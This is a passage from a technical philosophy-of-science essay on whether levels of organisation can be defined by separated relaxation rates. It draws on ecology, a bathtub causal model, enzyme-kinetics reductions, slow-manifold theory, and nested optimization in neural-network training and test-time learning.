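A realist who relies on rate gaps could drop size and composition and define levels by speed alone. Potochnik anticipates this and sets conditions. Any single relation chosen to define levels should let us compare levels across different entities and should at least loosely match the usual idea of levels. Whoever chooses it must also give up any implications of the usual idea that the chosen relation doesn't support.

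Most proposals fail when used to compare levels across entities. Composition fails for whales and yeast cells, as described earlier, and Potochnik adds that it gives some things no fixed level. A sodium ion ranks below the elephant that contains it, but the same ion could also be part of a salt solution. If an ordering divides one thing into parts without matching them to the parts of other things, she calls it a nest rather than a set of levels.

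Potochnik makes the same objection to DiFrisco, who bases levels on the rates of processes. His scheme covers only the physiological processes that keep an organism stable, and it ranks those processes rather than the things that take part in them. DiFrisco accepts that the rate of a process matters only in relation to other processes that interact with it locally. She infers from this that his scheme can't compare separate processes, even when the same entity undergoes them, and so it also produces nests.

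We can compare any two rates as numbers, but we learn nothing about two unrelated processes by putting them on the same level because their rates match. For example, the temperatures within a floor of the small building even out with a relaxation time of half an hour, and a chemical reaction in a distant laboratory may take the same time.

Potochnik's objection is strong against the claim that the world as a whole comes in levels. It matters much less for dividing one training process from the learning that goes on inside one network, because these two processes do interact, and the division requires only that one be nested in the other. But the objection does mean that if two different networks both have a fast level and a slow one, we can't infer that their fast levels have anything else in common.

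Potochnik allows that a local scheme of levels can work. The four levels of protein structure may be an example, since proteins are uniform enough for the same stages to apply to all of them. She worries that people stretch such schemes too far, and she thinks Simon did. He emphasized levels that arose when simple forms of life combined into more complex ones, but he also counted tissues and organs as levels. Those matter for how an organism develops but aren't stages in that evolutionary sequence.

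### Quasi-levels

Potochnik and McGill prefer continuous scales to levels, but they let an investigator draw boundaries at the scales where a different causal process becomes dominant. They call the ranges between these boundaries quasi-levels.

McGill's example is whether a bird species lives in a given area. At scales of a few metres, the answer depends on whether birds happen to reach the spot. At about a kilometre it depends on interactions with other species, at tens to hundreds of kilometres on habitat, and near the scale of a continent on climate. These are four quasi-levels, but someone studying a different question about the same birds might find different ones.

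The boundaries can also move when the question changes, even if the organisms are the same. A squirrel is about 0.1 metres tall and the oak it lives in about 10 metres. Some trees release their seeds in large bursts every few years, which is called masting. Explaining why masting evolved requires considering a whole population of squirrels against a single tree, because one squirrel can't eat enough acorns to make a difference. The difference in size hardly matters when studying how both species move north as the climate warms, because squirrels carry the acorns and so oaks and squirrels spread over similar distances.

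Potochnik and McGill hold that the hundredfold difference in height exists whatever the question, and that only the position of the boundary depends on what is asked. They conclude that we shouldn't expect quasi-levels to have any ontological significance. A realist could object that this goes too far, because given the question about masting, how many acorns a squirrel eats is a fact about squirrels, and so is the need to consider them as a population.

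The proposal has a less obvious difficulty when applied to time instead of space. In the two-floor building, with the same conductances and starting temperatures as before, the warmest room exchanges heat faster with its neighbour on the same floor than with the room on the other floor for about the first 2.1 hours. After that, the exchange between floors dominates. If the rooms on the warmer floor had started at 25.5 and 24.5 degrees instead of 30 and 20, the boundary would have come after about one hour, even though the relaxation rates are the same. A boundary based on which process dominates can therefore depend on the system's starting state as well as on its laws and the question asked.

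Potochnik also admits that quasi-levels may not be very useful. An investigator has to know which causes dominate at which scales before drawing the boundaries, so the boundaries are a record of what the search for causes found and can't be used to guide it.

### The bathtub

The arguments so far concern how people group things, but Weinberger argues in *Near-Decomposability and the Time-Scale Relativity of Causal Representations* that even what causes what can depend on the timescale. His argument concerns exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the part of the world that a model describes. This matters for levels because other parts enter a level only as constants or summaries. If which variables one can treat as constants depends on the timescale, then so do the levels.

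Weinberger starts from Simon's 1953 method for inferring causal direction from a set of equations. We can't tell from the gas law $PV = kT$ alone whether pressure causes temperature or the reverse. But if the gas is in a rigid container inside a heat bath, the container fixes its volume $V$ and the bath fixes its temperature $T$. We need both values before we can solve for the pressure $P$, and Simon took this order of solution as the causal order.

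Weinberger applies the method to a bathtub, using a model from Iwasaki and Simon. Water flows in at rate $Q_{in}$, the depth $D$ determines the pressure $P$ at the bottom, and the pressure and the drain size $K$ determine the outflow $Q_{out}$. He leaves the equations in general form, so take simple proportional laws and round numbers:

$$P = D, \qquad Q_{out} = KP, \qquad \frac{dD}{dt} = \frac{Q_{in} - Q_{out}}{10}.$$

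Depth is in centimetres, pressure is in centimetres of water, and flows are in litres per minute. Each centimetre of depth holds 10 litres. If $Q_{in} = 10$ and $K = 0.5$, the water settles at a depth of 20 centimetres, with a relaxation time of 20 minutes. Now make one change at a time, starting from that equilibrium:

| Change | Depth at first | Outflow at first | Depth after two hours | Outflow after two hours |
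|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pour in 40 litres | 24 | 12 | 20 | 10 |
| Double the drain size | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Double the inflow | 20 | 10 | 40 | 20 |

At first, the outflow depends on the depth and the drain but not on the inflow. After two hours, it depends only on the inflow. Enlarging the drain can therefore double the outflow for a minute, but doubling it for an afternoon requires opening the tap further.

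Simon's method gives a different causal order for each case. In the short run, depth determines pressure, which together with drain size determines outflow. At equilibrium $dD/dt$ is zero, so the inflow alone determines the outflow. The outflow and drain size then determine the pressure, and the pressure determines the depth, which reverses the short-run arrow between the two. Weinberger calls the equilibrium model counterintuitive and leaves open whether anyone could manipulate the outflow and the pressure independently, which a causal reading of the model might require.

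Two operations connect the models. Equilibration sets a variable's rate of change to zero, assuming it has had time to settle. Exogenization treats a variable as fixed from outside, because it changes too slowly or responds too weakly to matter over the period of interest. The first two steps of the reduction in singular perturbation similarly freeze the slow variable and let the fast one settle.

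Weinberger's example of exogenization is a wheat field. Over a few years, rainfall affects the wheat, but the wheat has no noticeable effect on the rainfall. Farming does affect the climate over a century. Similarly, a language model's training data are fixed during one training run, but people post what models write, and later models may train on it.

The obvious realist reply is that one set of equations governs the tub throughout and the two causal orders are approximations to it, so only the approximations depend on a timescale. Weinberger answers that causal models rest on assumptions about which variables are exogenous and which are independent. If those assumptions hold only at a particular timescale, he argues, every causal model needs one.

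This seems right about causal models, but a realist can accept that. The equations also contain the 20-minute relaxation time, which determines when each causal order will work.

A better answer for Weinberger's side is that even the supposedly neutral equations assume a timescale. Setting $P = D$ assumes that the pressure at the bottom adjusts instantly, although a pressure wave takes about a ten-thousandth of a second to cross 20 centimetres of water. Treating $Q_{in}$ as a constant assumes that the reservoir won't run low. A complete physical description might avoid all such assumptions, but nobody has one for a bathtub, let alone for a neural network in training.

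### Relative and conventional divisions

Even if the division into levels always depends on a timescale, it need not be conventional. A division is relative if one has to name a question or a timescale to make it definite, and conventional if the system still leaves a choice open after the question is fixed.

Whether the depth of water in the bathtub counts as constant or settled depends on the timescale one asks about. One minute after a change in the inflow, the depth has covered 5% of the distance to its new equilibrium, so it is close to constant. After two hours it has covered 99.8% and has settled. A person can choose which timescale to ask about, but the rate at which the tub adjusts determines the answer for each one, so the full set of answers is a property of the tub, just as its volume is.

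The division into levels is still partly a matter of convention. After 20 minutes the depth has covered 63% of the distance to equilibrium, and the equations don't determine whether to call it constant, settled or neither. A gap between the rates makes this choice matter less. Suppose we call a variable constant until it has covered 10% of the distance and settled once it has covered 90%. In the building with two floors, the temperature difference within a floor has settled after 1.2 hours, while the difference between floors counts as constant until 5.3 hours. Everyone who asks about a time between these two will divide the building in the same way.

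A stricter person who uses 5% and 95% gets a window from 1.5 to 2.6 hours. If the connections between floors were a hundred times weaker, that window would run from 1.5 to about 256 hours, and few people would have reason to argue about the percentages. The 10% rule gives a window only if the fast rate is at least 22 times the slow one.

The same distinction separates Allen's two kinds of level. The ordering of populations above organisms is conventional because it follows from how biologists define "population". The host is measurably larger than the parasites on its skin, so it forms their landscape for anyone who observes at their scale. This ordering is relative but not conventional. Potochnik and McGill's quasi-levels are also relative, provided the question is specific enough to determine which causes count as dominant.

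### Wimsatt's peaks

Wimsatt's picture of levels as peaks of regularity allows for all these cases. Observers who choose somewhat different scales will still find the same level when a peak is sharp, but they may disagree about the edges of a broad, low peak. Some parts of the world have no peaks. Potochnik and McGill consider Wimsatt an exception among defenders of levels because he doesn't claim that levels are universal.

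Potochnik reads Wimsatt as offering levels as a heuristic, a rough guide that researchers may use where it helps, and she doubts that it helps much. Researchers can take a system apart and relate the parts to the whole without assuming that the parts form a level. She suggests that thinking in terms of networks might serve them better, because it would prepare them for influences that cross scales. She is struck by how often outside influences shape local behaviour, though she concedes that she is an outlier on this.

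For relaxation rates, one can calculate when a peak is sharp. The momentum optimizer described earlier, with a decay factor of 0.9, covers the whole range from clear separation to none. When the learning rate times the curvature is 0.0001, momentum has settled after 22 steps by the 10% rule and the weight counts as constant until step 104, which leaves a window between the two. At 0.001, there is no window unless one accepts errors of about 18%. At 0.01, momentum and the weight oscillate together, and no choice of timescale separates them. All three values could occur in different directions of one network's loss, so a single training run could support both Wimsatt's view and Potochnik's.

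## Whether the split is a fact about the system

To claim that a system has levels of its own, one needs a split that stays the same under any choice of variables, clock and cut-off. A split based on relaxation rates is largely unaffected by the choice of variables and clock, at least near an equilibrium. It is less robust when a small parameter has to be chosen, and its sensitivity to the cut-off depends on how the rates are spaced.

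### Variables and clocks

The system follows $dz/dt = F(z)$, where $z$ is the vector of all the variables. At an equilibrium $z_0$, $F$ is zero. The eigenvalues of $A$, the matrix of partial derivatives of $F$ at $z_0$, give the relaxation rates.

Now describe the same system with new variables $u = \Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ and its inverse are both smooth. If $S$ is the matrix of partial derivatives of $\Phi$ at $z_0$, the new matrix is

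$$S A S^{-1},$$

which has the same eigenvalues as $A$. So the rates survive any smooth change of variables, including nonlinear ones.

The speed of a new clock may even depend on the state of the system. The equation then becomes $dz/ds = r(z)F(z)$ with $r$ positive, and the matrix at the equilibrium $z_0$ becomes $r(z_0)A$, so every rate is multiplied by $r(z_0)$. In the linear system with rates of 100 and 1, a clock with $r(z_0) = 1/2$ gives rates of 50 and 0.5, and their ratio is still 100.

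Both results depend on $F$ being zero. Where the system is moving, a change of variables adds a term containing $F$ and the second derivatives of $\Phi$, and a change of clock adds a term containing $F$ and the slope of $r$. Suppose a variable $q$ moves at constant speed, $dq/dt = 1$. Two copies of it stay the same distance apart, so its local relaxation rate is 0. The same motion has a rate of 1 if we track $e^{-q}$ instead, and 5 if we track $e^{-5q}$. *Natural parameter conditions for singular perturbations of chemical and biochemical reaction networks* (Eilertsen, Schnell and Walcher, 2022) therefore defines timescales only through eigenvalues near stationary points, and calls this restriction essential.

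The loss is less serious when the system drifts slowly. If $q$ moves at speed 0.01, the three rates are 0, 0.01 and 0.05, all still much slower than a fast variable with a rate of 1. So during a slow drift, moderate changes of variables can alter the exact ratio without closing a wide gap. This reasoning does not apply early in training, when a network's weights may be moving quickly.

The result about clocks also assumes that all the variables share one clock. With von Oswald's networks, one can switch from a clock that counts input positions to one that counts processor steps. This switch changes which events happen at the same time, so it isn't a rescaling of time, and it can change the ratio of rates.

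### Three small parameters for one reaction

The parameter $\varepsilon$ describes a family of systems, whereas a relaxation rate is a property of a single system. Tikhonov's theorem needs the family because it concerns what happens as $\varepsilon$ tends to zero. A single system does not determine the value of $\varepsilon$. For example, the toy nested optimizer's outer coefficient of 0.01 can be written as $\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, as $\varepsilon^2$ with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, or as $10\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon = 0.001$, without changing the optimizer.

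Biochemists have argued about this for decades because they need to know when a simplified equation is safe to fit to data. In their standard example, an enzyme binds a molecule called the substrate to form a complex. The complex either falls apart again or releases a product and frees the enzyme. Let $s$ be the concentration of free substrate, $c$ that of the complex, and $e_0$ the total amount of enzyme. Then

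$$\frac{ds}{dt} = -k_1(e_0 - c)s + k_{-1}c, \qquad \frac{dc}{dt} = k_1(e_0 - c)s - (k_{-1} + k_2)c.$$

The constants $k_1$, $k_{-1}$ and $k_2$ are the rates of binding, falling apart and forming product. If the complex settles quickly, one can set $dc/dt$ to zero, which gives the Michaelis–Menten equation

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = -\frac{k_2 e_0 s}{K_M + s}, \qquad K_M = \frac{k_{-1} + k_2}{k_1}.$$

Take $e_0 = 1$, an initial substrate concentration $s_0 = 1$, $k_1 = 1$ and $k_{-1} = k_2 = 49.5$, so that the Michaelis constant $K_M$ is 99.

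How small is $\varepsilon$ here? Briggs and Haldane used the ratio of enzyme to substrate, $e_0/s_0$, which is 1. Reich and Selkov used $e_0/K_M$, which is 1/99. Segel and Slemrod (1989), in *The Quasi-Steady-State Assumption*, estimated the fast and slow timescales of the reaction and arrived at

$$\frac{e_0}{K_M + s_0} = 0.01.$$

The Michaelis–Menten equation works well here, although by the oldest ratio it should fail. Near the end of the reaction, it predicts that the substrate declines at a rate of 0.500, while the true slow rate is 0.497.

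At equilibrium, the relaxation rates are 99.5 and 0.497, which differ by a factor of 200. None of the three small parameters is the ratio of these rates. If we change $k_{-1}$ to 98 and $k_2$ to 1, all three parameters stay exactly the same, but the rates then differ by a factor of about 10,000.

The parameters partly measure different things, so two chemists with different purposes can prefer different parameters without either choice being arbitrary. According to Eilertsen and colleagues, a small Segel–Slemrod parameter is necessary and sufficient for little substrate to disappear during the initial phase, while the complex builds up. It doesn't ensure a good approximation later. *Accuracy versus Predominance* (2025) instead measures accuracy by how well the reduced equation matches the motion on the slow manifold, and ignores errors that arise before the system reaches it.

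### Choosing the slow variable

A second reaction has $e_0 = 99$, $s_0 = 9{,}900$, $k_1 = 1$ and $k_{-1} = k_2 = 0.5$, so $K_M = 1$. Its Briggs–Haldane and Segel–Slemrod parameters are both about 0.01. The Michaelis–Menten equation works well for most of the reaction but is badly wrong over roughly the last hundredth of the substrate, where it predicts a final decline at rate 49.5 when the true slow rate is 0.497.

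The two reactions have exactly the same relaxation rates at equilibrium, so both have the same gap between fast and slow rates. The Michaelis–Menten equation fails for the second reaction because it treats free substrate as the slow variable. That reaction has so much enzyme that free substrate is bound almost at once, which makes it a fast variable.

The remedy is to follow the total substrate $T = s + c$, free and bound together. Binding and falling apart don't change $T$. Only the formation of product does, so $dT/dt = -k_2 c$. Near the end of the reaction, the complex settles to $c = e_0 T/(e_0 + K_M)$, and the two choices of slow variable compare as follows:

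| Reaction | True slow rate | Rate with free substrate as slow variable | Rate with total substrate as slow variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| $e_0 = 1$, $K_M = 99$ | 0.497 | 0.500 | 0.495 |
| $e_0 = 99$, $K_M = 1$ | 0.497 | 49.5 | 0.495 |

*Extending the Quasi-Steady State Approximation by Changing Variables* (Borghans, De Boer and Segel, 1996) showed that a simple change of variable of this kind considerably widens the range of conditions under which the approximation holds.

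This is consistent with the invariance of the rates, because the eigenvalues are the same in any variables. The reduced equation, however, depends on which variable someone treats as slow and which they eliminate. The system determines which choice is better. In the slow eigenvector of the second reaction, about 99.5% of the remaining substrate is bound to enzyme, so calculating that eigenvector shows that free substrate is the wrong variable to follow.

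### A systematic search for small parameters

One reply to the confusion over $\varepsilon$ is a systematic way to find small parameters for reactions of this kind, which Alexandra Goeke, Sebastian Walcher and Eva Zerz published in 2015. They consider all the constants of a model together and look for values at which a whole curve or surface of equilibria appears. *Classical quasi-steady state reduction* (Goeke, Walcher and Zerz, 2016) gives the conditions. If the surface has dimension $s$ in a system of $n$ variables, the matrix of partial derivatives must have rank $n - s$ there. Its kernel and image must together span the whole space. Its non-zero eigenvalues must have negative real parts, so that the surface attracts nearby states.

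For the enzyme reaction, $e_0 = 0$ is one such value. With no enzyme, no new complex can form, any existing complex decays, and every amount of free substrate is then an equilibrium. *Stochastic enzyme kinetics and the quasi-steady-state reductions* (2021) lists two more, $k_1 = 0$ and $k_2 = 0$. Because the conditions are polynomial equations, a computer can find the special values by algebra, without anyone guessing which constant should be small.

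But a real reaction has none of these constants at zero. It belongs to all three families at once, and each one gives its own reduced equation. For the first reaction, at the moment when $s = 1$, the true rate at which free substrate disappears along the slow manifold is 0.493. The three equations give these rates:

| Constant treated as small | Predicted rate at $s = 1$ |
|---|---|
| $e_0$ | 0.495 |
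| $k_1$ | 0.500 |
| $k_2$ | 0.962 |

The third is nearly double the true value because it assumes that complexes fall apart much more often than they form product, but in this reaction the two are equally likely. A system can belong to a family without being close to that family's limit.

*The Quasi-Steady-State Approximations revisited* (2019) notes that these special values show where a slow manifold comes from but do not define what counts as a "small" departure from them. *Hunting ε* (Eilertsen, Tyczynska and Schnell, 2021) calls this definition the missing piece, since a rate constant can only be small compared with another one.

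A study of a reaction in which an enzyme makes more of itself from an inactive precursor found that the path towards the limit also matters. The same simplified law becomes accurate as either the binding constant or the total concentration goes to zero. A line of equilibria appears when the binding constant goes to zero, and singular perturbation explains the result. When the total concentration goes to zero, there is only a single equilibrium with a zero eigenvalue, and the justification comes from centre manifold theory instead.

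A good reduction doesn't need a singular limit. *On the validity of the stochastic quasi-steady-state approximation* (2021) considers an enzyme reaction with a steady supply of substrate. Having little enzyme makes the usual approximation valid there, even though that condition isn't enough for singular perturbation theory to apply. Levels therefore shouldn't be defined as whatever singular perturbation theory can derive.

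The most promising answer goes back to the eigenvalues. Eilertsen and colleagues calculate the ratio of the slow rate to the fast one all along the line of equilibria and take its largest value as the small parameter. For small amounts of enzyme it is

$$\frac{k_1 k_2 e_0}{(k_{-1} + k_2)^2}.$$

For the first reaction this is 0.00505, the corresponding lower estimate is 0.00495, and the actual ratio at equilibrium is 0.00500. The ratio is largest where the substrate has run out. That point is a true equilibrium, so the ratio there doesn't depend on the choice of variables or clock. The other points on the line are equilibria only when $e_0 = 0$. With enzyme present, the substrate drifts at those points, and a change of variables can alter the ratio there, which may change its largest value.

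Eilertsen and colleagues say that the parameter controls the distance from the slow manifold only up to an unknown constant, so it isn't an error bound. They say that bounding the error also requires working out when the slow phase begins and how closely the two solutions agree afterwards. The parameter also doesn't identify a particular family, because it goes to zero when any one of $e_0$, $k_1$ or $k_2$ does.

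### Reduction without a chosen slow variable

The standard form of a singular perturbation problem has separate equations for fast and slow variables, so someone must sort the variables first. Eilertsen and colleagues suggest that systems in enzyme kinetics rarely come in this form.

The enzyme reaction with small $k_1$ is a simple case that doesn't. With the constants of the first reaction, setting $k_1$ to zero in the equations leaves

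$$\frac{ds}{dt} = 49.5\,c, \qquad \frac{dc}{dt} = -99\,c.$$

The complex decays quickly, but free substrate changes just as quickly during the decay because half of the complexes release their substrate unchanged. Neither variable's rate of change is proportional to the small parameter.

Coordinate-free singular perturbation theory works with such systems directly. It writes them as $dz/dt = h(z) + \varepsilon G(z)$, where $h$ is the fast part and $G$ the small one, and requires $h$ to vanish along a surface of equilibria. One factors $h$ into $N f$, where $N$ gives the directions of fast motion and $f$ is zero on the surface. The slow motion comes from projecting $G$ onto the surface along the fast directions, with the matrix

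$$\Pi = I - N (Df\,N)^{-1} Df,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $Df$ contains the partial derivatives of $f$. In the example, $f = c$, and the fast direction is $N = (49.5, -99)$. The small part at $c = 0$ is $(-s, s)$, because binding turns free substrate into complex. The projection is

$$\Pi = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \Pi \begin{bmatrix} -s \\ s \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} -0.5\,s \\ 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

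Free substrate is therefore lost at only half the rate at which it binds, because half of what binds comes back. This is the entry for $k_1$ in the table above, and deriving it did not require specifying a slow variable.

*A dynamical system for prioritizing and coordinating motivations* (2017) notes that Fenichel himself developed a coordinate-free notion of singular perturbation. Martin Wechselberger's 2020 book *Geometric Singular Perturbation Theory Beyond the Standard Form* is about systems of this kind. The theory removes the dependence on variables, but it still begins by dividing the equations into $h$ and $\varepsilon G$, which means choosing a family.

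### Which slow manifold

If a level is the motion on a slow manifold, it matters whether there is exactly one. Usually there isn't. Suppose a slow variable advances at a constant speed, $dy/dt = \varepsilon$, while a fast one decays, $dx/dt = -x$. The line $x = 0$ is a slow manifold, but a system that starts on any of the curves

$$x = C e^{-y/\varepsilon}$$

stays on that curve too. For $y$ between 1 and 2, $C$ no larger than 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, these curves all lie within $4 \times 10^{-44}$ of the line. They all meet the conditions in Fenichel's theorem, and no measurement could tell them apart.

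Near an equilibrium, the candidate manifolds can differ by more. If a slow variable $x$ decays at rate 1 and a fast variable $y$ at rate $k$, a system that starts on any curve $y = Cx^k$ stays on it. With $C = 1$, the curve at $x = 0.5$ is about $10^{-30}$ from the line $y = 0$ when $k = 100$, and 0.03 from it when $k = 4.9$. The choice of manifold therefore matters in practice only when the gap between the rates is narrow.

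There is often a principled way to choose. Haller and Ponsioen (2016), in *Nonlinear normal modes and spectral submanifolds*, proved that one of the candidates is smoother than all the others, provided that certain whole-number combinations of the slow eigenvalues don't add up to a fast one. They call it a spectral submanifold. In one of their examples,

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -\sqrt{24}\,y + x^2 + x^3 + x^4 + x^5,$$

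the candidates differ from one another by a multiple of $x^{\sqrt{24}}$, or about $x^{4.9}$. One can differentiate this term continuously only four times at $x = 0$. Only the candidate without it is infinitely smooth, and it is an ordinary polynomial. Smooth changes of variables preserve smoothness, so people who use different variables will pick the same curve.

The proviso is needed. If the rates are 1 and 2 and the forcing on $y$ is $x^2$, none of the candidates has a continuous second derivative, so none is smoothest. If the forcing is $x^3$, infinitely many are smooth.

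Researchers can also easily think they have found the slow manifold when they have not. Haller and Ponsioen re-examined a model of two masses on springs that Shaw and Pierre had analysed with a third-order approximation. The decay rates of its two modes are 0.0741 and 0.3759, a ratio of about 5. At that ratio, the slow manifold becomes unique only at the sixth order, so the third-order formula fits infinitely many surfaces.

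The theorem doesn't determine where to divide the rates. It applies equally to the slowest mode, the slowest two, or a group from the middle, as long as the whole-number condition holds, and each proposed split has its own smoothest surface.

In some systems, the existence of a slow manifold is in doubt. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz raised the problem in *On the existence of a slow manifold* (1986), using a five-equation model in which slow weather patterns interact with fast gravity waves. A year later, he and V. Krishnamurthy argued in *On the nonexistence of a slow manifold* that there was none. Near the state of rest, the fast part of the 1986 model has purely imaginary eigenvalues, so the waves oscillate without dying out. Normal hyperbolicity therefore fails, and Fenichel's theorem does not apply.

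A single oscillator shows the difficulty. Let $x'' = -x + p(t)$, where $p(t) = e^{-t^2/2\sigma^2}$ is a smooth push of height 1 that lasts for a time of about $\sigma$. If $x$ starts at rest, the push leaves behind an oscillation of amplitude

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}\;e^{-\sigma^2/2}.$$

This is 0.68 for $\sigma = 2$ and about 0.00005 for $\sigma = 5$. Slower pushes leave a far smaller oscillation, but they always leave some, and without damping it never fades. Later work on Lorenz's model suggested, as a compromise, that some system exponentially close to it does have a good slow manifold. The difference between a high frequency and a high relaxation rate matters for dividing levels, because an inner process that oscillates without damping is fast but doesn't settle.

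### Evenly spread rates

One system has relaxation rates of 1, 0.9, 0.01 and 0.009, and another has rates of 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Changing the variables or the clock doesn't change the order of the rates in either system.

In the first system, any threshold between 0.01 and 0.9 gives the same two groups. If we cut the list wherever one rate is more than $R$ times the next, any $R$ from about 1.2 to just below 90 gives two levels. In the second system, every step is a factor of 10, so the same rule gives four levels if $R$ is below 10 and one level otherwise. Someone who wants two levels there has to choose one of three possible boundaries by hand.

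The difference also shows up over time. Under the earlier 10% rule, a variable is constant until it has moved 10% of the way to equilibrium and settled once it has moved 90%. In the first system, the fast pair has settled by time 2.6 and the slow pair is constant until 10.5, so the system has two clear levels between those times. In the second system, at every moment from time 0.11 until about 2,300, at least one of the four variables is neither constant nor settled.

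Comparing rates in pairs doesn't help either. The 10% rule separates two variables only if their rates differ by a factor of at least 22. With rates of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, it separates the first variable from the third but doesn't separate the second from either, so no grouping satisfies all three comparisons.

A badly chosen measure can hide the difference between the two systems. If we cut each system in the middle and divide the faster of its two slow rates by its fastest rate overall, the ratio is 0.01 in both. If we divide by the slowest of the fast rates instead, the ratio is 0.011 in the first system and 0.1 in the second. Eilertsen and colleagues similarly warn that in reactions with one slow variable and several fast ones, the slowest of the fast rates is the one that matters. They add that a single number can't measure several ratios at once.

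Choosing a small parameter also means choosing a cut-off. If the second system's rates are written as $1, \varepsilon, \varepsilon^2, \varepsilon^3$ with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the system belongs to a family with four levels. If they are written as $1, 0.1, \varepsilon, 0.1\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it belongs to a family with two levels of two variables each. If only the first rate is held fixed and the other three shrink together, there are two levels, one with one variable and one with three. The theorems about limits apply to all of these families, provided their other conditions hold, so they don't determine which family should represent the system.

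In some physical systems, timescales don't separate. Lesne (2017), in *Time Variable and Time Scales in Natural Systems and Their Modeling*, distinguishes a system's intrinsic timescales, such as its relaxation times, from the scales at which someone observes it. She describes equilibrium as relative to a prescribed range of times, long enough for fast processes to even out but too short for slow ones to begin. At a critical point there is no such clean range. In a magnet at its critical temperature, for example, flipping a single atom's spin can have effects at every scale. In simple systems, critical points are rare and require exact conditions, but Lesne notes that slow relaxation can persist over a wide range of conditions in disordered systems.

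### Harmless and harmful choices

Near an equilibrium, the choice of smooth variables or of a common clock is harmless, since neither affects the ratio of the rates. The choice between slow manifolds is also harmless when the fast part is damped and the gap between the rates is wide. With a ratio of 100, replacing the slow manifold with the critical one introduces an error of about 1%, and the possible slow manifolds differ from one another by far less.

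A poor choice of slow variable or small parameter can cause large errors. In the second enzyme reaction, the predicted rate was wrong by a factor of about 100. But that choice was a mistake, not a matter of convention. The eigenvectors show which variable to follow, and a comparison with the full equations shows when a family is too far from its limit. Bousquet and Slotine's critical coupling similarly tests a split that someone has already proposed.

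For rates of 1, 0.9, 0.01 and 0.009, the choice of cut-off makes little difference. A realist can fairly say that this system has two levels near its equilibrium and that anyone who finds three is wrong. For rates of 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, a division into two levels is entirely conventional. Someone who makes it may have good reasons, such as a question about one particular timescale, but measuring the rates more precisely would not settle where the boundary goes.

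## Whether inner optimizers settle before outer ones move

The theorems about slow manifolds and averaging apply when the fast part settles, or at least has a steady average effect, while the slow part hardly moves. Whether a neural network meets these conditions depends largely on when its weights change. The weights stay fixed in most deployed models and change between inputs in pre-training. The hardest cases are systems that also change their weights while the inner process is still running.

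### Deployment with frozen weights

When the weights are frozen, the outer rate is zero and the weights are constant, so the split between levels is exact whether or not the inner process ever settles.

While a model is in use, the outer optimizer has finished and the weights it produced are frozen. Frozen weights have no law of change, so under the definition used here they don't form a level. Their separation from the model's running variables is trivial, because the fixed constants of any computer program are separate from its running variables in the same way, and nobody would count those constants as a level.

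### Pre-training and resets

During pre-training, the network reads a batch of many sequences with its weights fixed, and the optimizer then changes the weights once. The hidden state starts from the same initial value for every sequence. Let $\theta$ stand for the weights, $B$ for the number of sequences in a batch, $L$ for their length, and $\ell_{b,t}$ for the prediction error at position $t$ of sequence $b$. Plain gradient descent then makes the update

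$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\ell_{b,t}(\theta).$$

The sum includes the errors at early positions, where an in-context learner has almost no context to learn from. It gives no special weight to the state where the inner process would eventually settle.

The two-parameter toy optimizer shows how much this matters. In that system $w$ relaxes towards $\theta$ at rate 1, and the outer objective is lowest at $w = c$. Now reset $w$ to zero at the start of every episode of length $T$, hold $\theta$ fixed during the episode, and choose the $\theta$ that minimizes the outer objective averaged over the whole episode. Within an episode $w = \theta(1 - e^{-t})$, so the best choice is

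$$\theta = c\,\frac{T - 1 + e^{-T}}{T - \tfrac{3}{2} + 2e^{-T} - \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-2T}}.$$

| Episode length, in inner relaxation times | Best $\theta$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | $2.19\,c$ |
| 5 | $1.14\,c$ |
| 20 | $1.03\,c$ |
| 100 | $1.005\,c$ |

The outer optimizer compensates for the slow start by setting the target too far out. The reduced equation, which assumes that $w$ has settled, predicts $\theta = c$ in every row. Lowering the outer learning rate doesn't help, because the resets still restart the inner process. The reduced equation becomes accurate only when episodes last many inner relaxation times.

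Some inner learners have no relaxation time. Suppose the inner process estimates an unknown number by averaging the examples it has read. The twentieth example moves the estimate a twentieth of the way toward that example, and the hundredth moves it a hundredth of the way. The estimate keeps improving but does not converge exponentially, so it has no constant rate to compare with the outer process's rate.

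Averaging over episodes handles both cases. The fast motion is now a whole episode, and the slow dynamics are gradient descent on an episode's expected error. The reset guarantees a single starting state, so the problem of several long-run patterns doesn't arise. The weights must still change little over the number of batches needed to average out sampling noise. This condition depends on the learning rate and the noise but doesn't involve the inner relaxation time.

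So pre-training can follow a clean slow law even if the inner process never settles. But that law depends on episode length, as the table shows, so training a model on longer sequences changes the outer problem.

### Weights that change during use

A system that learns in use can stay within the first two regimes. In test-time training, a program adjusts a model's weights to the task at hand, often using a few solved examples, and then freezes them to produce an answer. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmark of visual puzzles, partly credits this kind of adaptation for the top scores in its 2024 and 2025 competitions. If the hidden state resets after each adjustment, the process is a small training run followed by deployment with frozen weights.

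The harder case is a hidden state that survives a change of weights, as can happen in Hope, whose blocks update as it reads. Suppose each weight update moves the inner process's settled value by an amount $\Delta$, and a fraction $q$ of the state's distance from that value remains by the time of the next update. Just before each update, the state then trails its settled value by

$$\frac{q}{1 - q}\,\Delta.$$

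If updates are five inner relaxation times apart, the lag is 0.7% of $\Delta$. If there are ten updates per relaxation time, the lag is $9.5\,\Delta$. Even that lag may be harmless. If each update moves the settled value by only 0.01%, the state is still within 0.1% of it. The inner process can therefore stay close to its settled value as the weights change, without settling between updates, provided each update is small.

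The formula assumes that the updates don't depend on the state's lag. If they do, the two processes can start to oscillate together, as they did in the toy optimizer when the outer coefficient exceeded a quarter of the inner rate.

### Inner loops stopped after a few steps

Programmers usually stop an inner loop early because running it to the end is expensive. Let the toy's inner parameter take $k$ steps of gradient descent, each of which leaves a fraction $r$ of its distance to $\theta$. It ends at

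$$w_k = \theta + r^k (w_0 - \theta).$$

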